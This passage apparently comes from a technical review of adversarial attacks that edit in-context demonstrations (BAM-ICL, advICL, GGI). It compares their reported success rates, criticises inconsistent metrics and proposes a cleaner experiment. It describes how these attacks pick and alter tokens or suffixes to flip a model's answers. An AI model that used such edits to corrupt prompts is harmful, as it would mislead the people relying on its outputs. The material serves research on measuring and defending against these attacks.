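| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The embeddings of the first and third demonstrations moved equally far. The third gets half as large a share as the first because its embedding was originally twice as long, so the same movement was proportionally smaller.

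Chu and colleagues average the shares over several runs and save them for the real attack. That attack uses different demonstrations, so it assigns the shares by position. In this example, whichever demonstration comes first gets half the budget. Because the shares depend on position, shuffling the demonstrations can weaken the attack.

### From embeddings back to words

In the second stage, which the paper calls online, the demonstrations arrive one at a time. The attacker can edit only the current one and can't see later ones.

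For each demonstration, BAM-ICL picks the tokens to which the loss is most sensitive, up to three. It then runs projected gradient ascent again, on that demonstration alone and within its own budget. The earlier demonstrations stay in the prompt in their altered form.

The altered embedding usually matches no word, so BAM-ICL has to map it back to the vocabulary. It collects the words whose embeddings are within the budget of the original, keeps the few nearest to the altered embedding, and chooses the one that raises the loss most. This step may lose some of the effect, since the best embedding may have no good word near it.

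### Learned shares against equal shares

Chu and colleagues tested BAM-ICL on SST-2, AG News and OLID, a dataset of tweets labeled as offensive or not. Their main results are for four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, but they also tested LLaMA and Mistral models. They compared the learned shares with equal shares and with the first stage used alone as an attack, which alters all the demonstrations at once and so avoids the second stage's restrictions. They define the attack success rate as the percentage of manipulated demonstrations that produce the malicious behavior, which differs slightly from the usual definition.

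These are the success rates with three demonstrations for the smallest and largest OPT models, in percent:

| Model | Dataset | Equal shares | Learned shares | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | SST-2 | 37.9 | 47.3 | 70.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | AG News | 17.4 | 24.9 | 39.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | OLID | 26.5 | 35.7 | 53.2 |
| OPT-30B | SST-2 | 29.3 | 36.9 | 57.5 |
| OPT-30B | AG News | 14.1 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
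| OPT-30B | OLID | 21.5 | 29.4 | 44.0 |

Learned shares beat equal shares in every main test, by 6 to 11 points. The gap is similar on Mistral-7B, with 44% against 34% on SST-2 with four demonstrations. This advantage is moderate, and altering all the demonstrations at once works better still, by 12 to 23 points. Including the time to work out the shares, BAM-ICL takes slightly longer per demonstration than altering them all at once, and more than twice as long as using equal shares.

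The advantage of learned shares over equal shares shrinks or disappears in some settings. When the attacker could change only the minimum number of tokens, success rates with learned shares were between 6% and 12%, and in one case equal shares did slightly better. The researchers also tested an OPT model on four harder language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, equal shares lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 54.6% and learned shares lowered it to 39.6%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy under the two methods was nearly the same, at 40.2% and 40.1%.

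Chu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that did not require mapping numbers to words. They trained a small model to infer linear functions from numerical examples, whose inputs the attacker could alter directly. The model's error rose faster with learned shares than with equal ones, so the benefit of learned shares does not come only from how BAM-ICL chooses its words.

One table in the paper doesn't match the others. It tests whether the shares carry over to another model, and gives success rates on SST-2 of 61% with one changed token and 93% with three, for an OPT model with four demonstrations. The appendix, also with four demonstrations, gives about 10% for the minimum number of tokens and under 50% for the maximum. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact rates deserve little weight until it is explained. The comparison between learned and equal shares is more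 reliable because it comes out the same way in nearly every test.

### Fluent text with the opposite meaning

Chu and colleagues present the quality of the altered text as one of BAM-ICL's main strengths. In a sample of 100 altered demonstrations, perplexity stayed close to that of the originals, averaging 13.8 with one changed token and about 16 with three (raw perplexity, not its logarithm). It was also lower than for GGI, the suffix attack by Zhou and colleagues, although Chu and colleagues state in the appendix only that "more than half" of the individual outputs beat GGI. Cosine similarity to the original text was higher with learned shares than with equal ones.

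Neither measure shows whether the altered text keeps its original meaning. In the paper's own examples, "Excruciatingly unfunny and pitifully unromantic" becomes "Wonderfully hilarious and marvelously unromantic" but is still labeled "negative". Another review labeled "negative" now describes plenty of interest in a riveting and superbly acted film. An OLID tweet that called someone an idiot now calls them a genius but is still labeled "offensive".

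These texts read smoothly, and opposites such as "funny" and "tragic" can have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. But the demonstrations are now wrong, so a model that follows them and calls a good film bad has arguably learned what they showed. The examples support Qiu and colleagues' criticism of this attack. Because Chu and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, we can't tell from them how often this happens, but the success rates must include some such cases.

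### Gradients without access to the model

Both stages use gradients, although Chu and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot see inside the model. Even the step that converts the result back into words uses the loss and a table of word embeddings.

Instead of using a surrogate model, such an attacker could estimate the gradients from many trial prompts, but the paper describes no procedure for this. It tests some edits on models other than the one used to prepare them, but these tests are separate from the main results. The appendix also shows that the learned shares differ between models, which the researchers give as their reason for learning them separately for each one. Learning them separately only makes sense if the attacker can compute gradients on the target or a very similar model. The success rates above are therefore best read as results for an attacker with gradient access.

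The second stage raises a similar question about the query, which the attacker isn't supposed to know yet. The loss that guides the edits measures how badly the model answers that query, so the attack must use a substitute, perhaps a sample query like the dummy in ICLPoison, or the label of the current demonstration. The paper doesn't specify which, so anyone reproducing the attack would have to check the published code.

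## Why do published success rates differ so much?

Published success rates for attacks on demonstrations range from under 10% to 100%. The attacks differ, but two groups also got very different rates with the same attack, advICL. Wang and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on one dataset, and Yu and colleagues got 14% when they repeated the attack on that dataset in 2024.

### The same attack, run again

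Yu and colleagues ran advICL on LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations, using the same software package as the original. They drew the demonstrations at random and averaged over three draws. They kept three of the original datasets and added MR (film reviews), CR (product reviews) and MNLI, a task like RTE but with three labels ("yes", "no" and "maybe"). These are the results next to the original ones for LLaMA-7B, in percent:

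| Dataset | Original, clean | Original, under attack | Original, success rate | Re-run, clean | Re-run, under attack | Re-run, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.2 | 40.2 | 56.42 | 92.66 | 61.49 | 33.64 |
| RTE | 61.8 | 0.0 | 100.00 | 73.04 | 62.58 | 14.32 |
| TREC | 58.4 | 5.4 | 90.75 | 76.07 | 61.85 | 18.69 |
| MR | – | – | – | 92.67 | 71.49 | 22.86 |
| CR | – | – | – | 91.31 | 70.49 | 22.80 |
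| MNLI | – | – | – | 53.63 | 36.21 | 32.48 |

The re-run's average over six datasets is 24.13%. The order of the three shared datasets also reversed, with RTE the easiest to attack in the original and the hardest in the re-run.

Chance can't explain gaps this large. The smallest, on SST-2, is 23 points. If the original SST-2 figure comes from 500 independent trials, its 95% interval is about 52% to 61%. The trials probably reused the same queries, so the true interval is wider, but it would have to be several times wider to include 34%.

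LLaMA-2-7B's answers did depend on its demonstrations. When Yu and colleagues searched for harmful changes to the labels instead of the inputs, accuracy fell by 89% of its clean value on average. In another test, they replaced half of the demonstrations with unrelated text from news articles, and accuracy fell by only 4%. The few edits found by advICL therefore did more harm than a much larger change that wasn't selected for its effect.

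### Tighter limits and different templates

Yu and colleagues write in their appendix that they "mostly" followed the original implementation, with two exceptions. They capped the edits at 15%, whereas the original had only a similarity limit. On RTE and MNLI, where each input has two texts, they allowed edits only to the second, which is usually much shorter.

The 15% cap on changed words probably stopped few attacks, so it is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues report how closely the altered text in their successful attacks matched the original on BLEU, a score that counts shared runs of one to four words. Changing one word affects one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, so if the changes are few and scattered, the score falls by about 2.5 points for every 1% of words changed. With eight demonstrations, the average scores were 92.6 on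 SST-2, 95.8 on RTE and 97.6 on TREC, which imply that roughly 3%, 2% and 1% of the words were changed. The cap could still have mattered if it applied to each demonstration separately, which the appendix doesn't specify, because it would then allow only one changed word in a ten-word question.

The restriction to the second text may well have lowered the success rate on RTE, where it kept the attack from altering most of each input. But MNLI had the same restriction and one of the highest success rates in the re-run. TREC's rate fell from 91% to 19% even though it had no such restriction.

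The templates also differed. The original prompts for SST-2 and TREC open with an instruction that lists the permitted labels. The re-run's templates have no instruction except on MNLI, and on TREC they use different label words, such as "human" instead of "Person". However, in the original's template test, the attack was more successful without the instruction and markers. If a missing instruction had the same effect on LLaMA-2-7B, the re-run should have produced higher rates than the original.

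### Similar demonstrations and a vote among neighbors

Yu and colleagues also tested prompts whose demonstrations came from a retriever, a program that picks the stored examples most similar to the query. They used three retrievers. BM25 compares words, while SBERT and Instructor compare embeddings. Averaged over the six datasets, the results were:

| Choice of demonstrations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
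|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.90 | 60.7 | 24.13 |
| BM25 | 81.36 | 60.2 | 27.68 |
| SBERT | 83.17 | 57.2 | 31.49 |
| Instructor | 82.57 | 57.1 | 31.25 |
| Random, with a nearest-neighbor vote | 79.98 | 16.9 | 77.20 |

(The averages under attack are calculated from the detailed results. The BM25 success rate contains a slip. On SST-2 the paper prints 25.63%, but its own accuracies give 15.63%, which would lower the average to 26.7%.)

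Retrieval made the attack somewhat more successful overall. The paper's explanation is that the model relies too heavily on demonstrations that resemble the query. In one example that fits this explanation, the query is about a dispute between Slovenia and Croatia over territorial waters, and the retrieved demonstration is about Slovenia's population. The demonstration's second text, "slovenia has 5.5 million inhabitants", has the label "false". Changing "million" to "billion" leaves that label correct but flips the model's answer to the query from "true" to "false".

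The effect is modest, though, and on SST-2 retrieval made the attack less successful. With BM25, average accuracy under attack was almost the same as with random demonstrations, so the higher success rate mostly reflects higher accuracy before the attack. Each retriever also gave only one set of demonstrations per query, while accuracy under attack with random demonstrations varied by 1 to 6 points between draws.

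The nearest-neighbor vote did far more damage. In this method, the system first runs the model on stored examples and saves the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. When a query arrives, the system compares the query's probabilities with the saved ones, finds the closest matches and lets their labels vote. The score for a label $c$ is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(c \mid p) + \alpha\,V(c), \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

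where $P(c \mid p)$ is the model's own probability for the label and $V(c)$ is the vote.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a small edit to a demonstration shifts the probabilities enough to change which examples count as neighbors. The attack can then affect the vote as well as the model's own answer. With eight demonstrations, apparently only four neighbors vote, so changing one or two of them can change the result.

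That is plausible, but it is unclear how much weight the vote gets. If $V(c)$ is a share between 0 and 1, the vote can overturn the model's answer only when the model's lead is below 25 percentage points, since $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$. But the printed formula seems to add up the votes without dividing by their number, which would give them much more influence. Either way, the vote wasn't worth using here because it left clean accuracy practically unchanged.

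### Typos that a thousand queries share

A third set of figures comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose GGI attack learns suffixes that push the model toward one chosen answer. In a 2025 version of their paper, they compare GGI with a typo attack modeled on advICL. The typo attack replaces letters with their neighbors on a QWERTY keyboard, and it had little effect on LLaMA3.1-8B.

The baseline's task is harder than advICL's original one, so this result may not mean that advICL fails on newer models. The baseline reuses the same altered demonstrations for all 1,000 test reviews and aims to make the model answer "positive" to every one. A typo that changes the answer on one borderline review may have no effect on the others. advICL starts a new search for each query and can try hundreds of altered prompts, of which only one has to work.

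*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of mismatch. It is mainly about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, but its argument also applies to attacks on demonstrations. A success rate estimates an underlying quantity, and comparing two rates makes sense only if the quantities are comparable. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Success in at least one of hundreds of attempts and success with one shared set of demonstrations are no more comparable than those two survival rates.

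The typo baseline is more useful for comparing models, because the task stays the same. These are its results on SST-2 with eight demonstrations, with accuracy on positive and negative reviews in percent:

| Model | Clean, positive | Clean, negative | Typos, positive | Typos, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 58.4 | 76.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | 77.8 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 82.7 | 92.4 | 99.8 | 8.8 |
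| LLaMA-13B | 95.8 | 90.0 | 97.5 | 87.6 |

The same kind of edit almost completely controlled the answers of two models but had almost no effect on LLaMA-13B. It raised OPT-6.7B's average accuracy by 5 points, and typos raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy on AG News from 63% to 78%.

The original advICL figures in the table above come from LLaMA-7B, one of the two fragile models. The change of model is therefore the best available explanation for the low rates in the re-run. The evidence is indirect, because neither group ran advICL on both LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. A simple, direct test would be to run advICL on both models with the same template, demonstrations and limits.

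### Correct answers that were close to guesses

Clean accuracy also differed between the two studies. Correct answers that are close to guesses are easy to overturn, and LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy on RTE was only 61.8%.

A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the classifier knows the answer to a share $k$ of the queries and guesses evenly among the $L$ labels on the rest. Its accuracy is then

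$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{L}$$

With $a = 0.618$ and $L = 2$, $k$ is only 0.236. The other 38.2 points of accuracy come from lucky guesses, which make up 62% of the correct answers. Here is the same calculation for the shared datasets:

| Dataset | Original, lucky share of correct answers | Re-run, lucky share of correct answers | Gap between the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 62% | 37% | 86 points |
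| TREC | 14% | 6% | 72 points |
| SST-2 | 8% | 8% | 23 points |

If an attack overturned every lucky guess and nothing else, its success rate would equal the share of correct answers that were lucky guesses. The difference in clean accuracy would then explain about 25 points of the gap on RTE, 8 on TREC and almost none on SST-2. Real models' answers don't divide neatly into knowledge and guesses, and a model can have low accuracy because it confidently favors one label. The near-chance accuracy casts doubt on the 100% success rate on RTE more than it explains why the two studies disagree.

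### One result, four success rates

The two studies also define success differently. Wang and colleagues count correct answers that become wrong, while Yu and colleagues take the relative fall in accuracy. For advICL, the two definitions give almost the same rate, because there is no reason to attack a query that the model already gets wrong. On SST-2, the originally reported accuracies give a relative fall of $(92.2 - 40.2)/92.2$, or 56.40%, and the published rate is 56.42%.

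For an attack that forces one answer on every query, the choice of formula matters much more. With eight clean demonstrations, LLaMA3.1-8B classified 97.4% of the positive SST-2 reviews and 81.0% of the negative ones correctly, an average of 89.2%. After the GGI attack, the figures Zhou and colleagues report are 100% and 0%. The takeover is complete, yet average accuracy is still 50%, and the relative fall is

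$$\frac{89.2 - 50}{89.2} \approx 44\%$$

Other common measures give different figures for the same outcome:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Relative fall in accuracy | 44% |
| Correct answers that became wrong | 45% |
| Negative reviews that received the answer "positive" | 100% |
| All reviews that received the answer "positive" | 100% |

The first two differ slightly because the attack also corrected the few positive reviews that the model had previously got wrong.

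An average of 50% assumes equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 reviews at random, and nearly all their SST-2 accuracies under attack are multiples of 0.2 points, which would fit 500 of each kind. The same complete takeover would appear as a relative fall of 34% with 600 positive and 400 negative reviews, or 54% if those numbers were reversed.

The relative fall in accuracy can rank a less successful attack above a more successful one. The typo baseline completely controlled OPT-2.7B's answers but lowered its average accuracy by only 26%, because that accuracy started at 67%. On LLaMA-7B, the baseline had only partial control, but average accuracy fell by 38%.

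Counting all the answers that match the target has the opposite problem, since it includes answers the model would have given anyway. An earlier version of the GGI paper appears to use this measure, and reports a 68.2% success rate for suffixes of *random* tokens on GPT2-XL with eight demonstrations. But GPT2-XL already gave the target answer, "positive", about 61% of the time with unaltered demonstrations, so the random suffixes added only about 7 points.

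### What a comparable report would have to state

*JevBreak* (2026), a study of a different attack, reports its results in a better format. It calculates success only on queries that each model initially gets right and states how many there were. It calculates accuracy under attack on all 240 queries, so readers can compare it directly with clean accuracy, and it gives 95% intervals. When one classifier's accuracy drops to zero under attack, the paper also reports that the classifier's clean accuracy was only 65%. The 100% success rate therefore means that the attack overturned 156 correct answers.

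Comparable figures also have to measure what they are supposed to measure, which is the other condition that Chouldechova and colleagues set. BAM-ICL's success rates include demonstrations that now mean the opposite of what their labels claim, and some of the failures in the ICLPoison tests may be answers that were not labels at all. For attacks on demonstrations, a report would need to state at least:

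- the exact model and the full template, and whether the model chose among the permitted labels or wrote freely;
- the number of queries in each class, with accuracy before and after the attack for each;
- how many correct answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right;
- whether each query had its own search or shared its demonstrations with others, and how many altered prompts the attacker could try;
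- which parts of a demonstration the attacker could edit, and whether the limit applied to each demonstration or to the whole prompt;
- how often the edits changed a demonstration's meaning so that its label no longer fitted;
- the success rate of random edits under the same limits and with the same number of attempts.

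## Does the attack get stronger as demonstrations are added?

Developers add demonstrations because they usually make models more accurate. Wang and colleagues concluded that extra demonstrations also make a model easier to attack, and most later results support this. In nearly all of these experiments, though, the attacker could alter every demonstration, so adding demonstrations also gave the attacker more text to edit. It is therefore hard to tell whether the attacks got stronger because the prompt had more demonstrations or because the attacker could edit more text.

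### Growth from one demonstration to eight

With LLaMA-7B on DBpedia, advICL's success rate was 59.39% with one demonstration, 91.33% with four and 97.72% with eight. The rate rose at both steps for every model and dataset (in percent, for one, four and eight demonstrations):

| Dataset | GPT2-XL | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 80.9 → 98.8 → 99.4 | 59.4 → 91.3 → 97.7 | 48.2 → 88.2 → 96.1 |
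| RTE | 63.3 → 92.6 → 97.7 | 77.6 → 99.7 → 100.0 | 57.9 → 91.9 → 99.1 |
| TREC | 25.2 → 61.2 → 76.1 | 42.0 → 78.4 → 90.8 | 32.7 → 79.1 → 79.4 |
| SST-2 | 14.1 → 61.6 → 82.2 | 41.9 → 44.0 → 56.4 | 28.1 → 45.3 → 67.1 |

The average over the 12 combinations goes from 48% to 78% to 87%.

The suffix attack GGI, which pushes the model to answer "positive" to every review, grew even more steeply on some models. Zhou and colleagues report the share of negative SST-2 reviews that each model still classified correctly under attack:

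| Model | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 37.8 | 13.4 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 42.2 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 73.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 |

With unaltered demonstrations, LLaMA3.1-8B got between 81% and 92% of these reviews right. Two altered demonstrations therefore reduced its accuracy only slightly, while eight determined all of its answers. On the first three models, two altered demonstrations already determined every answer, so adding more could not make the attack stronger.

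### Where the growth stalls or reverses

advICL's success against LLaMA-7B on SST-2 rose only from 41.90% to 56.42%, and even that rise is a little misleading. Accuracy under attack was 40.0% with one demonstration and 40.2% with eight. What changed was clean accuracy, which went from 69.0% to 92.2%, so the attack had more correct answers to overturn. A developer who expected this attack would have lost nothing by using eight demonstrations instead of one, and without an attack would have gained 23 points. In the other 11 combinations, accuracy under attack did fall between one and eight demonstrations.

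Adding demonstrations sometimes lowered the model's accuracy even without an attack. Vicuna-7B's clean accuracy fell from 77.2% with one demonstration to 41.4% with eight on DBpedia, and from 60.0% to 38.6% on TREC. The answers it still got right were probably easier for any attack to overturn.

With the shorter SST-2 template, which has no instruction or markers, advICL's success against LLaMA-7B was almost flat, at 81.0%, 81.6% and 87.1%.

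On LLaMA-7B, GGI was less effective on AG News with eight demonstrations than with four, although Zhou and colleagues cite their AG News results as further evidence that more demonstrations help the attacker. GGI was meant to make the model label every article "tech". With four demonstrations, the attacked model correctly classified 0% of world articles, 20% of sports articles and 0% of business articles. With eight, those figures were 29.6%, 56% and 0%. Clean accuracy on the three topics also rose, but only from 77% to 88% on average, which is too little to explain the difference.

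Adding demonstrations may also not help a weaker search. Zhou and colleagues compared GGI with a simpler greedy search that doesn't use gradients. Against LLaMA3.1-8B on SST-2, the greedy search lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.0% to 53.0% with two demonstrations, but only from 91.6% to 88.4% with four. With eight, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 84.8%. More demonstrations allow more possible edits, and a weaker search may miss the effective ones.

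The results on unseen queries are mixed too. Wang and colleagues tested T-advICL, a version of their attack that prepares one set of altered demonstrations for many queries, on queries it had not used in preparation. They measured success as the relative fall in accuracy. For LLaMA-7B with one, four and eight demonstrations, the results in percent were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative fall |
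|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 63 → 76 → 79 | 17 → 17 → 22 | 73 → 77 → 72 |
| SST-2 | 67 → 83 → 94 | 56 → 56 → 55 | 15 → 33 → 41 |
| TREC | 55 → 52 → 59 | 43 → 31 → 30 | 22 → 41 → 50 |
| RTE | 67 → 65 → 64 | 53 → 56 → 58 | 20 → 14 → 10 |

TREC was the only dataset on which accuracy under attack clearly fell as the number of demonstrations grew. On SST-2 it hardly changed, and the success rate again rose because clean accuracy rose. On RTE the attack got weaker. With eight demonstrations, RTE was the easiest of the four datasets to attack when advICL searched separately for each query, and the hardest when one set of edits had to work on many queries. Wang and colleagues do not explain this.

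### Beyond eight demonstrations

Yu and colleagues ran advICL on LLaMA-2-7B with up to 16 demonstrations. Their detailed accuracies give these relative falls, in percent:

| Dataset | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 27.8 | 26.6 | 33.6 | 34.1 |
| RTE | 11.3 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 19.5 |
| MR | 18.1 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 24.9 |
| CR | 18.4 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| MNLI | 17.6 | 29.4 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
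| TREC | 13.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 29.1 |
| Average | 17.7 | 21.6 | 24.1 | 26.1 |

So the average rises by about 8 points while the number of demonstrations grows eightfold, far less than in the original tests.

The growth in the last step, from 8 to 16 demonstrations, is doubtful. For 16 demonstrations, the paper reports the same accuracy under attack for RTE and TREC, 59.21%, with the same spread of 8.90 points. The two datasets differ in task and number of test queries, so this looks like a copying error. RTE and TREC account for all of the growth in that step, since the average over the other four datasets is 27.9% with 8 demonstrations and 27.0% with 16.

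When the SBERT retriever chose the demonstrations, the average fall grew by about the same amount, from 25% with 2 demonstrations to 34% with 16. With the nearest-neighbor vote, it grew more, from 64% to 82%.

Running time may be one reason researchers seldom test longer prompts. Yu and colleagues report that attacks on 16 demonstrations usually took five hours or longer, while most of their other attacks took one to two and a half hours.

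Chu and colleagues tested BAM-ICL on prompts with 3 and 12 demonstrations. Quadrupling the demonstrations raised the attack's success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points on each combination of four OPT models and three datasets. For OPT-30B on SST-2, for example, it rose from 36.9% to 42.1%.

However, clean accuracy in this comparison is exactly 2.00 points higher with 12 demonstrations than with 3 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Separate measurements would almost never agree so precisely, and the paper doesn't explain it, so the comparison deserves little weight for now. In separate results in the appendix, average attack success over four models and three datasets rose from 34.3% with four demonstrations to 37.0% with eight when the budget of altered tokens was largest. With the smallest budget, it rose from 8.0% to 8.7%.

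Qiu and colleagues use prompts with 32 demonstrations, but they vary the share that they alter and not the total.

### More demonstrations also meant more edits

"Adding demonstrations" can mean at least three things:

- adding altered demonstrations and allowing the same amount of editing in each;
- spreading a fixed total amount of editing over more demonstrations;
- adding clean demonstrations beside a fixed number of altered ones.

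In almost all the results above, the attacker can change more text as demonstrations are added. advICL applies its similarity limit to each demonstration separately, so each added demonstration can also be altered. GGI adds a suffix to every demonstration. Yu and colleagues cap the edits at 15% of the text, which allows more edited words in a longer text.

advICL also gets more attempts. With 50-word demonstrations, the search can test up to 200 edits in a 1-shot prompt and 1,600 in an 8-shot prompt. Suppose again that any single edit had a 1 in 500 chance of flipping the answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be 33% with one demonstration and 96% with eight. That is a large increase in "success" from extra attempts alone, even if no single edit became more harmful.

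Extra attempts are less likely to explain why GGI gets stronger as demonstrations are added, because its search runs in rounds and tests a fixed number of candidate prompts in each, however many demonstrations there are. The increase could still come from the extra suffixes.

BAM-ICL comes closest to testing a fixed total because it divides one overall budget among the demonstrations. But that budget limits how far the embeddings may move. The attacker may still change up to three tokens in each demonstration, or up to 9 in a 3-shot prompt and 36 in a 12-shot prompt. Chu and colleagues also don't state whether the overall budget was the same for both prompt lengths.

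One of their tables allows a better comparison. For an OPT model on SST-2, it gives success rates by the number of changed tokens per demonstration:

| Tokens changed in each demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 78% |
| 2 | 75% | 89% |
| 3 | 93% | 99% |

The attack succeeded 75% of the time when it changed two tokens in each of four demonstrations, and 78% of the time when it changed one token in each of eight. Both settings change eight tokens in total, so spreading the changes over twice as many demonstrations made hardly any difference. With one token changed per demonstration, going from four demonstrations to eight raised success by 17 points, but it also doubled the total number of changed tokens.

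This is what one would expect if the total amount of editing mattered more than the length of the prompt. It is only a hint, because these are the same rates that are far above those elsewhere in the paper, for unexplained reasons. The table also shows a larger difference for the same comparison, 63% and 73%, on GPT2-XL with budget shares learned on OPT.

### How small shifts could add up

A toy model shows why the three meanings of "adding demonstrations" can lead to different results. It uses log-odds, a scale on which separate influences on a probability can simply add up. For a probability $P$, the log-odds are

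$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. A correct answer with a probability of 89% has log-odds of about 2.1. Suppose there are only two labels and each altered demonstration lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.3. After $a$ altered demonstrations, the log-odds are $2.1 - 0.3a$, and the answer flips when this falls below zero.

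| Demonstrations | Total shift | Log-odds | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 altered, 0.3 each | 1.2 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 8 altered, 0.3 each | 2.4 | −0.3 | 42% |
| 8 altered, 0.15 each | 1.2 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 4 altered, 0.3 each, and 4 clean | 1.2 | 0.9 | 71% |

The attack fails with four altered demonstrations and succeeds with eight, although each does no more harm in the longer prompt than in the shorter one. If the total shift stays at 1.2, doubling the number of demonstrations changes nothing. The last row assumes that clean demonstrations have no effect. If each instead raised the log-odds by 0.1, the probability would be 78%.

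The model can also account for slowing growth. An answer that starts at 60% has log-odds of 0.4 and flips after two altered demonstrations. If many correct answers start near 60%, the first few altered demonstrations will flip most of them, while answers that start with higher probabilities will take more.

This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the shift of 0.3 and the effects of real demonstrations may not add together. If a model in effect averaged over its demonstrations, eight altered ones would do no more harm than four. Shifts can also be much larger than 0.3. In the advICL example with the footballer, edits to three demonstrations took "Athlete" from 89% to below 48%, so its log-odds fell by more than 2.1 in total, an average of over 0.7 per altered demonstration.

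### Adding clean demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues tested added clean demonstrations as a defense. They took prompts with four demonstrations altered by GGI and added a few clean ones, such as two, either before the altered ones or between them and the query. On SST-2, the share of negative reviews that the models classified correctly was:

| Model | Four clean demonstrations | Four altered | Altered, with clean ones first | Altered, with clean ones last |
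|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 93.8 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.4 | 19.0 | 69.6 | 17.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 88.0 | 13.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 91.6 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 43.8 |

Clean demonstrations placed at the start recovered between 40% and 86% of the lost accuracy across these four models and two datasets of film reviews. They recovered at most 63% when placed at the end, and nothing in three of the eight cases.

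Adding clean demonstrations can also weaken an attack, so more demonstrations do not always make a model easier to attack.

It is less clear why the clean demonstrations helped. They might dilute the altered ones, but that does not easily explain why they often had no effect at the end of the prompt, right next to the query. Or they might make the attack's suffixes less effective, since GGI had chosen those suffixes for a prompt without the clean demonstrations. These models process text from left to right, so the clean demonstrations can change how a model processes a suffix only if they come before it. This would explain why the order mattered so much on Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-13B, though not why it hardly mattered on LLaMA3.1-8B.

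The difference matters because an attacker who expected the clean demonstrations could include them while choosing the suffixes. If the clean demonstrations help because they disrupt suffixes tuned without them, much of the benefit might disappear against such an attacker, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

Chu and colleagues tried the same defense against BAM-ICL, placing one clean demonstration at the start of the prompt for each altered one. The defense reduced BAM-ICL's success substantially less than GGI's, especially in longer prompts. This may be because BAM-ICL's edits depend less on the exact text around them, but the experiment didn't test that.

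### An experiment that would separate the causes

Four kinds of prompt would be enough to tell the three effects apart:

| Prompt | Altered demonstrations | Clean demonstrations | Edits in each altered one | Total edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of adding altered demonstrations with a fixed limit on the edits to each, as most studies have done. A and C have the same number of edits, so a difference between them would come from spreading the edits over a longer prompt. Comparing A with D would show the effect of clean demonstrations.

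The attacker should prepare new edits for each kind of prompt and, for D, should know where the clean demonstrations will be. Researchers would need to test D with the clean demonstrations placed first, last and mixed in with the others. Each search should use the same number of model runs, and a random search with that many runs would show how much of the success comes from the number of attempts alone.

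Researchers could use only queries that the model answers correctly with both four and eight clean demonstrations, so that changes in clean accuracy don't affect the comparison. The longer prompts should also include the four demonstrations in A, because some demonstrations influence the model more than others. With 500 queries for each kind of prompt, a difference in attack success of about 6 percentage points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers could also record the log-odds of the correct answer before and after each attack to check whether the shifts from separate demonstrations add up.

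The same design would work with 16, 32 or more demonstrations, and on current models, which accept far longer prompts than GPT2-XL or LLaMA-7B.

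## Do altered demonstrations work on inputs and prompts the attacker has not seen?

A developer usually writes one set of demonstrations and places it before every query. A shop that sorts customer messages might use the same eight examples for thousands of messages a day. If altered demonstrations work on messages the attacker has never seen, one change to those examples could make a large share of the answers wrong. Otherwise the attacker needs new edits for each message and a way to insert them before the model reads it. Chu and colleagues treat the need to work on unseen inputs as the main difference from older attacks, which succeed once they fool a model on one input.

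An attack transfers if its altered demonstrations also work on a query or prompt for which the attacker did not prepare them.

### Edits prepared for one query

Wang and colleagues took demonstrations that advICL had altered to spoil one answer and placed them before other queries from the same dataset. They averaged accuracy over different sets of demonstrations and queries and reported its relative fall. With eight demonstrations on LLaMA-7B, the results in percent were:

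| Dataset | Success rate on the attacked query | Other queries, clean accuracy | Other queries, accuracy with altered demonstrations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 97.72 | 78.55 | 52.66 | 32.96 |
| SST-2 | 56.42 | 93.65 | 71.36 | 23.80 |
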